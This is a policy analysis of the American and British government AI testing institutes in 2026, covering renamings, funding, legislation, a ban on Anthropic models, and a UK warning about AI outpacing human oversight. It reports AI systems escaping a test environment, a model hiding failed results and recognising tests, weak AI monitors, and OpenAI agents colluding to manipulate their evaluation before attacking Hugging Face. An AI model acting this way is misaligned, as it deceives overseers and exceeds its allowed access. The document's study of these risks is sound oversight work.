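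Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). He complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a subject it was assigned to study under the Action Plan. He also pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just escaped a test environment and reached the open internet while the centre had no permanent director.

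Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the web pages and the block on publication. He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. His account of Fall's departure was inconsistent, since he wrote in the body of the letter that Fall had resigned and in the questions that the White House had reportedly ousted him. He asked for answers by 1 September, but no reply from Lutnick appears to be public. The White House did not respond when the Associated Press asked it specific questions about the centre in the autumn.

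### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 under export controls, which normally limit what companies can sell or send abroad. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban". The controls also covered Mythos, and Anthropic took both models offline.

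The two sides gave different accounts of what had led to this. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied", while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) puts much of the blame on personal clashes. It also mentions a report by Amazon, which Anthropic dismissed in a blog post after the models went offline.

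The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out the lack of technical evidence for the controls. Anthropic said it had worked with government officials to test the model and had received assurances that the model was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an expert-led evaluation behind the decision.

The centre played a small part in the episode. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The Monday after the ban, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the people who fought over the decision were Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles pressed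 the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Lutnick lifted the controls at the end of June after saying he was satisfied with the company's security plans, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Experts normally advise and politicians decide, so the centre's lack of a final say is not a scandal in itself. It would be more worrying if officials withdrew a model, and later allowed it back, with little regard for the tests. Transformer's account suggests that this happened, but it can't be confirmed because the centre's evaluation of the model is secret and may have supported either decision.

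On 26 June, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" but thought it the best way to get wider access approved. Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved in this case too.

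The two companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable give another hint of the centre's standing. They list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies kept private.

### Licensing without a licence

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that the result is a de facto licensing system because a company needs the government's permission in practice, even though the order disclaims any such requirement. A developer who saw what happened to Anthropic after it released a model and then fell out with officials would have good reason to treat a voluntary process as compulsory, and OpenAI's grudging statement suggests that it did.

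The framework drew criticism from both left and right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only". Cato calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that the industry could not reasonably have expected export controls as a punishment.

"Licensing" is not quite accurate, because under an ordinary licensing law a company can read the criteria, apply, and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. By mid-October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered to Britain, whose institute had nearly lost access to unreleased American models that autumn.

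On 2 September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the legal group Protect Democracy had sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding the information.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the centre does under the framework. Before Fall resigned, Transformer noted reports that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was drawing up. If it did, the centre may have regained some of what it lost in June.

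### A bill to make the centre permanent

Meanwhile, Congress was working on a bill that would have settled some of these questions in public. On 18 June Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sponsored the failed 2024 bill, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists the Democrat Valerie Foushee and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, among the first co-sponsors. The committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

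The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. A draft of 16 June, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sets out the director's main duties:

- evaluate and improve protections against misuse of AI and attacks on it, including jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models
- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
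- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare American AI capabilities with those of the adversaries
- support voluntary standards, and publish a definition of the frontier systems that the centre covers

The draft does not use the word "safety", even in the statement of purpose, where Obernolte's 2024 bill had kept it. It does not mention loss of control either, although the director could probably study it as a risk to national security or under a clause on interpretability. The draft permits staff exchanges and joint work with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries, which would give the partnership with Britain a legal basis.

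The centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. The government could not use information from developers to regulate them, or publish it without their consent. The companies cooperate in exchange for these limits, which may also have helped win the unanimous vote. The limits would also preserve an imbalance in which the centre publishes its reports on Chinese models but keeps those on American models private.

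The draft would have addressed some of the centre's troubles in 2026 better than others.

| Trouble in 2026 | What the draft provides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The White House forced out a director | The commerce secretary appoints a director within three months | Small, because the director has no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Others took the main decisions | A place in every White House process on AI policy, and the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council | Considerable, though the centre could still lose the argument |
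| Officials halted publication | The director "may" publish evaluations | Small, unless the director is willing to defy the White House |
| Low pay and few staff | Up to 15 technical experts on higher salaries | Useful for recruitment |
| No statutory basis | A legal mandate that expires after five years | Strong until it expires |

Some lawmakers wanted to go further and take the centre out of NIST. The draft allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study making it a separate agency within the department. Transformer's sources described talks about moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. One argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products.

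The bill got no further before the midterm elections. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a physics organisation's tracker, listed seven co-sponsors in mid-November, five Republicans and two Democrats, but no action after the committee vote on 25 June. In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also put the centre into law. Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* describes the new version as reflecting Trump's Action Plan and the centre's "pro-innovation rebranding". Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their predecessors lapsed in the same way two years earlier.

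### The money

The centre's budget is small under every proposal that has got anywhere.

| Amount a year | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | What Congress appropriated for the 2026 fiscal year |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund |
| $20 million | What H.R. 9363 would authorise from 2027 to 2032 |
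| $100 million | Obernolte's proposed amendment to the bill |

Published comparisons with Britain differ in whether they include the loan. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation and put the centre's budget at an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer added the loan and put it at a little over a sixth. The loan is temporary, so the $10 million appropriation is the better guide to the centre's regular funding.

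Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the duties in his own bill. He offered an amendment to raise it, then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figure. Babin also supported a higher amount. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented an increase by barring bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

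House members who supported the centre had also asked for funding in April. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that funding NIST and the centre for the 2027 fiscal year would support American innovation and competitiveness through the Action Plan. Asking a Republican Congress to fund a Republican president's programme was probably the best case they could make. The centre had received no visible increase by November.

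### "Super Intelligence"

The centre's second renaming resulted mainly from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, which told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but under the order the term also covers simple AI such as spam filters.

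By the following day, NIST had renamed its AI landing page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, though the page's menu still listed an "AI Risk Management Framework". The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 28 October, when Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark as a CAISSI partner.

When Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he also gave it a new list of tasks. The later change to CAISSI came from a government-wide instruction on vocabulary, and the centre's mission still concerns commercial systems and their security, so that change is weak evidence of a new attitude to testing. The same administration replaced the June 2025 name within 17 months, which shows that choosing a name to please an administration can settle little. H.R. 9363 would give the centre its fourth name since 2023 and put "AI" back into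 it.

### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, by Garance Burke, relies on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. It does not name the office or explain what informal reporting would involve. The centre formally remains part of NIST, under Raman.

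Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could shape decisions on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. In September, she and Nicholas Garcia had argued in the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions were making it harder for any federal agency to provide neutral technical oversight.

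Others see an opportunity in the arrangement. The centre suffered in June partly because its experts were far from the decision-makers, and direct access to the White House could give them more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience lends this view some support. Ian Hogarth had direct access to Downing Street when he built the UK taskforce, and Jade Leung of the UK institute also advises the prime minister on AI.

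The centre's recent history supports the critics' case. The White House had already reportedly removed one director because of a former employer, and one of its officials had helped to stop the centre's reports. An informal line could make such interventions easier and also harder to trace, because unwritten requests leave Congress little to ask about. There is less evidence of the promised benefits. The White House answered the Associated Press's questions with a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, but did not mention more money or a larger role for the centre.

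### The company commitments and the auditors

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, on the same day as the order on terminology. After reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press.

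Some deadlines followed on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The centre has no publicly known role in the accord or the audits, though it would be an obvious candidate because it has tested most of these companies' models and NIST mainly writes standards. Its staff may still help with the January standards, or may already be doing so privately.

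The day before Trump signed the accord, Garcia and Siegel Singh had warned that AI companies choose their own outside assessors, who then have a reason to keep their clients happy. They proposed a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a similar role for the centre in the Great American AI Act, a broader package they have not introduced. Their draft would move the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee the auditors. It stalled largely because most Democrats opposed overriding many state AI laws, which the draft would also do, so companies are hiring auditors without a federal body to license them.

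## Britain's institute warns the prime minister about loss of control, 2026

Labour stayed in office when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and he gave the UK's AI Security Institute more to do. On 22 September he committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it expected to play a key role in that work.

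### New directors and new money

Adam Beaumont, the AI Security Institute's director in 2025, held the post on an interim basis. He had previously been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the institute. Henry de Zoete was director by early September 2026, and Nate Burnikell was director of research by November.

Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute from 2023, gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the move to personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover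 Institution.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones across Britain. So until September, the technical head of the body that tests companies' models was also helping the government to attract AI investment. The two jobs had different aims, though there is no sign that this affected a test.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the Budget put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. Only the testing is clearly the institute's work, and the statement gives no separate figure for it, so the £500 million can't be read as the institute's budget. But even a tenth of it would make a large difference to the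 institute, which spends about $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned Burnham about AI systems that help to build their own successors. In their main conclusion, which Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham*, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

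The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, explains how AI could come to improve itself. Companies' AI agents already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI does more of this research as it improves, each improvement could help produce the next. When this loop needs no human intervention, it is called recursive self-improvement.

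Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the directors' warning that AI development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". The two trends would be harder to manage together than separately, because people would be less able to see what the systems are doing and would have less time to repair the monitoring.

Much of their evidence about speed came from the companies. The fullest summary of that evidence is in German, in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) gives the institute's own figures on hacking.

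| Measure | Earlier | Later | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by AI agents for each day an OpenAI researcher works | Half a day at the start of 2026 | Nearly six eight-hour days | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | Under 1% in February | 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Pace at which models improve | The previous pace | About twice as fast | METR |
| Time in which the length of hacking tasks AI can finish alone doubles | Eight months | Under five months by February | UK institute |

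OpenAI's figure measures how much its agents work, not how much they achieve. The company also reported that agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. It valued their use in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding shares. Faisal points out that nobody has independently audited these numbers or Anthropic's.

Anthropic's 26% also depends on what it means for AI to "lead" a piece of work. GovAI, an AI policy research group, describes the same figure in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. That still leaves a person at least nominally in charge. GovAI took the number from Anthropic, so its paper doesn't corroborate the letter.

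METR's estimate bears most directly on whether progress is speeding up. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is independent of the developers, but it too relied on their internal data. The hacking figures are the most reliable in the table because the institute ran those tests itself. It found that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still. Completing longer hacking tasks is evidence of growing ability, but it doesn't establish that AI research caused the growth.

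### How well people can still watch the systems

As evidence on oversight, the directors cited the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, a new model and the first that OpenAI had put in its "High" category for AI self-improvement. Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. It also hid failed results from reviewers.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and in 2025 the institute had found only a few cases in which one did. But at 85%, testers can no longer assume they are seeing how a model behaves when it thinks the consequences are real.

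The institute also tested whether Astra could supervise other AI systems, since there are now too many agents for people to check by hand. Astra missed 19% of known violations in the records it reviewed, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that Astra accepted, in which case a reviewer might do better without it. Newer models also increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out intermediate steps, which removes one of the main things a human or AI reviewer could read.

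According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system had flagged around 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Many of the flagged records may have been trivial, but at that rate a reviewer would probably miss any particular serious one unless the system ranked it near the top.

The strongest example was a real incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. This comes close to loss of control because the operators did not know there was anything to stop.

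### What the directors admitted they did not know

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, though they did not predict that the techniques would fail. This assessment matches what the institute's alignment team had written in May 2025.

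The directors' least certain claim was about speed. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the warning hard to disprove, because clear evidence could be lacking whether or not the warning is right. Following the measures behind the warning makes it easier to assess. The directors' case would be weaker if AI's share of research at the companies levelled off, or if the doubling time for hacking tasks grew longer again.

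The institute acknowledged that progress could slow as well as speed up. Its primer also covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. Most of that evidence would have to come from the developers, who were also the source of most of the letter's evidence on automation.

### Burnham takes the warning to Parliament

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. It appeared on 30 November while he was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who examine the prime minister's record. He read its main conclusion to them, including the words about being highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes him as saying it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

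The prime minister had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, about their own research and how worried they were. But their companies had a stake in the answer. The institute's assessment came from inside the government, and he quoted it as the basis for his policy.

In 2025 Kyle had raised the risks from the models themselves in *Letter AI Security Institute*, but he left them out of his press release on the renaming. Burnham's press release is mainly about human control of AI. It also uses "safety", the word Kyle had removed from the institute's name. Burnham promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the G20's agenda, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help in ensuring the "safety" of frontier models. By then the institute was the British government's main authority on loss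 of control, which the word "security" does not obviously cover.

A cyberattack the previous week made the hearing urgent. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office was slightly more cautious because investigators were still at work, and said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. The attack gave MPs a recent example of how AI could be misused against a public service, though it has little bearing on whether AI will escape human control.

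### Four guardrails and a compact

Burnham wants other governments to agree on four "guardrails". Britain had made some progress towards each by December, mostly through the institute and mostly without legal force.

| Guardrail | What it would mean | What Britain had in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | The institute's research on control and alignment, with no reliable method yet |
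| Transparency | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | A request to companies from the prime minister |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Tests by the institute, with the developer's consent |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it | Tests of safeguards, and a bill on cyber defences |

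The human-control guardrail is the hardest to write into an agreement. Governments can promise to share information or admit inspectors, and others can check whether they did. But the institute had just told Burnham that no known method ensures that a highly capable AI system will do what people want, and if that is right, nobody can promise that it will. A serious version of this guardrail might therefore have to limit what companies build until they can demonstrate control, which Burnham did not propose.

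Burnham planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which leaders would sign at their summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubled every five months, it would grow more than fivefold in twelve months.

The United States is the biggest obstacle to a compact. In September, Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A compact without the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based could still help governments compare tests and report incidents, but it could do little about recursive self-improvement inside those companies.

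At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. This should help the institute's findings reach senior ministers whose departments have no other reason to read them. Its remit is to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, and like most such committees, it will last only as long as a prime minister finds it useful.

The institute's most immediate new task is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It began preparing in October, when it set out the practices it considered most urgent for frontier developers. It argued that several ways of managing risk had fallen behind AI's capabilities and that dangers were emerging earlier, during development.

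The institute's main method is to evaluate models shortly before their public release, which may be too late. According to ai-monitor, companies now use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. By the time testers get a model, it could already have helped to design its successor or broken out of the company's network. Standards for how companies run models internally would fill part of this gap, provided that somebody could check whether the companies followed them.

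### Whether a voluntary institute is enough

As the institute became more important, its lack of power became more noticeable. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a 23 October article for the parliamentary magazine The House, Taylor (2026) asked whether it was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on AI agents, but saw it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

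The institute's most obvious weakness is its access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (which still calls the body the AI Safety Institute) reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham also faced questions about Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", describing an extinction risk in the same terms that his predecessors' ministers had used for fraud and hacking.

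A law requiring companies to hand over their models would have strengthened the institute's position, but perhaps by less than the law's supporters hope. The obstacle that autumn was a request from the Trump administration, and a company might have delayed its British launch rather than defy Washington. Britain can set conditions for products sold in Britain, but it has much less control over a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California, where the institute thinks the risk is growing.

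A duty to report incidents might be easier to enforce and would address a problem that has already occurred. After the attack on Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, it also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements".

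The committee's letter also discusses the government's closeness to the companies. It expresses concern that Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had taken a global lobbying role, apparently a reference to his job at Anthropic. His agency had also helped fund the institute's Alignment Project.

The institute's conduct in November partly answers critics who dislike its closeness to AI companies. Its directors gave the prime minister unflattering findings about OpenAI's newest model and figures that make Anthropic's human oversight look thin. A body captured by the companies would probably have been less critical. But the institute got some of its evidence through that closeness, and the letter would have been much less informative without the companies' data.

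Defenders of the present arrangement argue that expertise gives the institute influence that formal powers would not. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) describes the institute as a blueprint for other governments and reports that the Trump administration was considering similar rules for vetting models. In the article, Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, argued that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do it. His own request to work for Anthropic makes him an awkward advocate for this view.

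tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, calls the institute the "Crown Jewels" of the government's work on AI and one of Britain's few sources of international leverage. The blog's author wants to add verification technology, meaning tools that let countries check whether others are keeping an agreement about AI. That would suit the Manchester Compact, which could otherwise depend on the same kind of trust as the institute's arrangements with developers.

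The institute has not publicly asked for the power to compel companies. In October it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort, whose results could later inform formal standards. This is a sensible position because the institute needs the companies' continued cooperation. But it would probably have written the same thing even if it privately wanted more power, so the statement is weak evidence that the voluntary system works.

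Parliament has limited means of finding out about such warnings. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute, and that nobody had confirmed a meeting until that week. A busy summer may explain the delay. The public learned of the November letter because Burnham wanted them to, and another prime minister could have kept the same warning private. A statute could require the institute to report to Parliament regularly.

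Burnham's announcement of 30 November mentions only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and does not revive the AI bill that Kyle had postponed. The cyber security bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover public services like the one that had just been attacked. None of these measures gives the institute a right to access AI models or legal status separate from its ministry.

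## Did reframing cause the survival?

Both institutes lost the word "safety" in 2025, and both still existed in December 2026. It is tempting to conclude that they survived because ministers and supporters began to describe their work as security and national competitiveness. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The institutes were in danger.
2. Their supporters reframed the work to meet that danger.
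3. The reframing changed what politicians decided.
4. What survived is what the founders built.

The evidence for each premise differs between the two countries. Research on how government agencies die helps with the first.

### How often governments abolish agencies

Political scientists used to think that American agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that only 27 of 175 agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objects that comparing those two years misses every agency created after 1923 and gone by 1973, and so favours durable agencies. He followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis prints it as 62%. In many cases another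 body took over the work.

Lewis counts an agency as dead only if it loses all its functions, or if its name, location and function all change. The US centre has had two new names and a partly new mission, but it has stayed inside NIST, so it counts as a survivor.

*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) is a similar study of 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. The two studies identify several features that made abolition more likely, and the US centre had most of them in early 2025.

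| Feature | Yearly risk of abolition | The US centre in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The president's party has changed since the agency's creation | About 67% higher (Lewis) | Yes |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | About twice as high (Lewis) | Yes |
| The agency has no statute | About twice as high (Lewis) | Yes |
| The agency's budget is in the smallest quarter | About three times as high (Boin and colleagues) | Probably |

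An unfriendly president and a unified government together multiply an agency's risk of being ended by a little over three. But agencies in Lewis's data ended at an average rate of just under 4% a year, so even at three times that rate the centre would probably have survived 2025. Its real risk may have been higher. Boin and colleagues left out units inside larger agencies because these are easier to end, and Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the government's annual manual. Neither study covers Britain.

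### The danger in 2025

The American centre was in danger of losing almost all its staff in February 2025. Most of the danger had passed by early March, when NIST spared the technical staff. Lutnick renamed the centre three months later.

The premise that the institute was at risk of closure is weak for Britain. A month before the renaming, ministers had agreed in writing to enlarge the institute, and there is no public sign that anyone in government wanted to close it. Britain did stand to lose access to American models, so if the new name protected the institute from anyone, it was from the US government. But the new name didn't prevent the Trump administration from asking developers in 2026 to withhold unreleased models.

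The institutes may face a greater risk of abolition later. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), found that this risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work. Both institutes will reach that age around the end of 2028. The United States elects a president in November 2028, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

### Who did the reframing

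American supporters of the centre chose their words to suit the new administration. Trade associations and advocacy groups offered Lutnick a "security-focused approach", and Brookings was willing to give up both the word "safety" and research on loss of control. But supporters were already talking about competition with other countries in 2024, when Biden was president, so that argument was not simply a response to Trump. The instruction to resist foreign regulation came from the Commerce Department, and the supporters had not asked for it.

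In Britain the minister announced the new name, and there is no public evidence that the institute's staff proposed it. The two institutes mostly accepted what the politicians in charge of them decided, so "reframing as a survival strategy" is a poor description of what they did, though it describes some lobbyists in Washington quite well.

Accepting the reframing may have been the safer course. Boin and colleagues counted the purposes that agencies added to or removed from their official mission statements over decades. Changing the mission made no measurable difference to survival overall, but the timing of the change did. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about seven times the usual risk of abolition. Those that changed it two years before had about four times the usual risk, and those that waited until two years after had about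 an eighth. The researchers suggest that an unprompted change attracts political attention and makes an agency look as if it has problems.

These results are only suggestive for the two institutes. The study counted laws, and no legislature had acted on either institute. Agencies already in danger might also be more likely to rewrite their missions, so the rewriting may not have caused the danger.

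### What the new vocabulary changed

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires a politician who would have closed an institute but was persuaded not to. Nobody has publicly described such a change of mind. The order of events is also evidence against the new American name having saved the institute, since NIST had already spared the staff. If Axios's sources were right that officials still planned in late May to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, the department had decided to keep the centre while "safety" was still in its planned name.

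NIST's AI Safety Consortium kept "safety" in its name for about a year after the centre dropped it. It became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium around the end of May 2026, according to The National (2026). NIST said that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the reorientation would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. A body with "AI Safety" in its name therefore survived inside the Commerce Department for about sixteen months of Trump's second term. However, it was a less tempting target than the centre, since outsiders did much of the work and NIST had already removed "AI safety" from its members' agreement.

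The bills in Congress allow a rough comparison, because each used a different vocabulary.

| Bill | Treatment of "safety" | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2024 | Kept the name AI Safety Institute | Passed committee, no floor vote |
| House bill, 2024 | Dropped it from the name, kept it in the purpose | Passed committee, no floor vote |
| House bill, 2026 | Absent from the June draft | Passed committee, no floor vote by mid-November |

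Removing the word "safety" did not get anyone further, and it brought no visible increase in funding, since Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre both before and after the renaming. But Republicans controlled the House committee in 2026 and the president disliked the old vocabulary, so a bill for an "AI Safety Institute" might never have reached a vote.

MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed the 2025 renaming to Republicans' "aversion to the word 'safety'". That seems about right, and it suggests that dropping the word let Republicans in Congress defend the centre without appearing to defend a Biden project. This would have made it easier to leave the centre alone, which is a real benefit but not enough to explain its survival.

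The broader national security argument may have mattered more than the name. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave officials a reason to want Chinese models tested, and they needed people who could run the tests. The effect of that argument is difficult to separate from the effect of DeepSeek itself.

### Other reasons to keep the institutes

The companies wanted a single federal contact. OpenAI asked for one in its "front door" proposal of March 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported a permanent centre the previous October, before Trump's election. If company support was decisive, one would expect the centre to keep the parts that suit developers, such as voluntary tests with private results, and to drop public reports on American models. This is more or less what happened. But officials also had security reasons for secrecy, and the White House later weakened the centre's role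 as single contact by giving other agencies the lead on hacking tests. The explanation is also of little use for Britain, which had no comparable mix of federal agencies and state laws.

The popular explanation that the centre survived because it cost little fits the research poorly. Boin and colleagues found that the smallest agencies were the most likely to be terminated, perhaps because few people depend on them, and Lewis found no clear effect from having a separate line in the budget. Closing a $10 million centre would have saved almost nothing, as its defenders pointed out, but low cost only removes one reason to close an office and doesn't give anyone a reason to fight for it.

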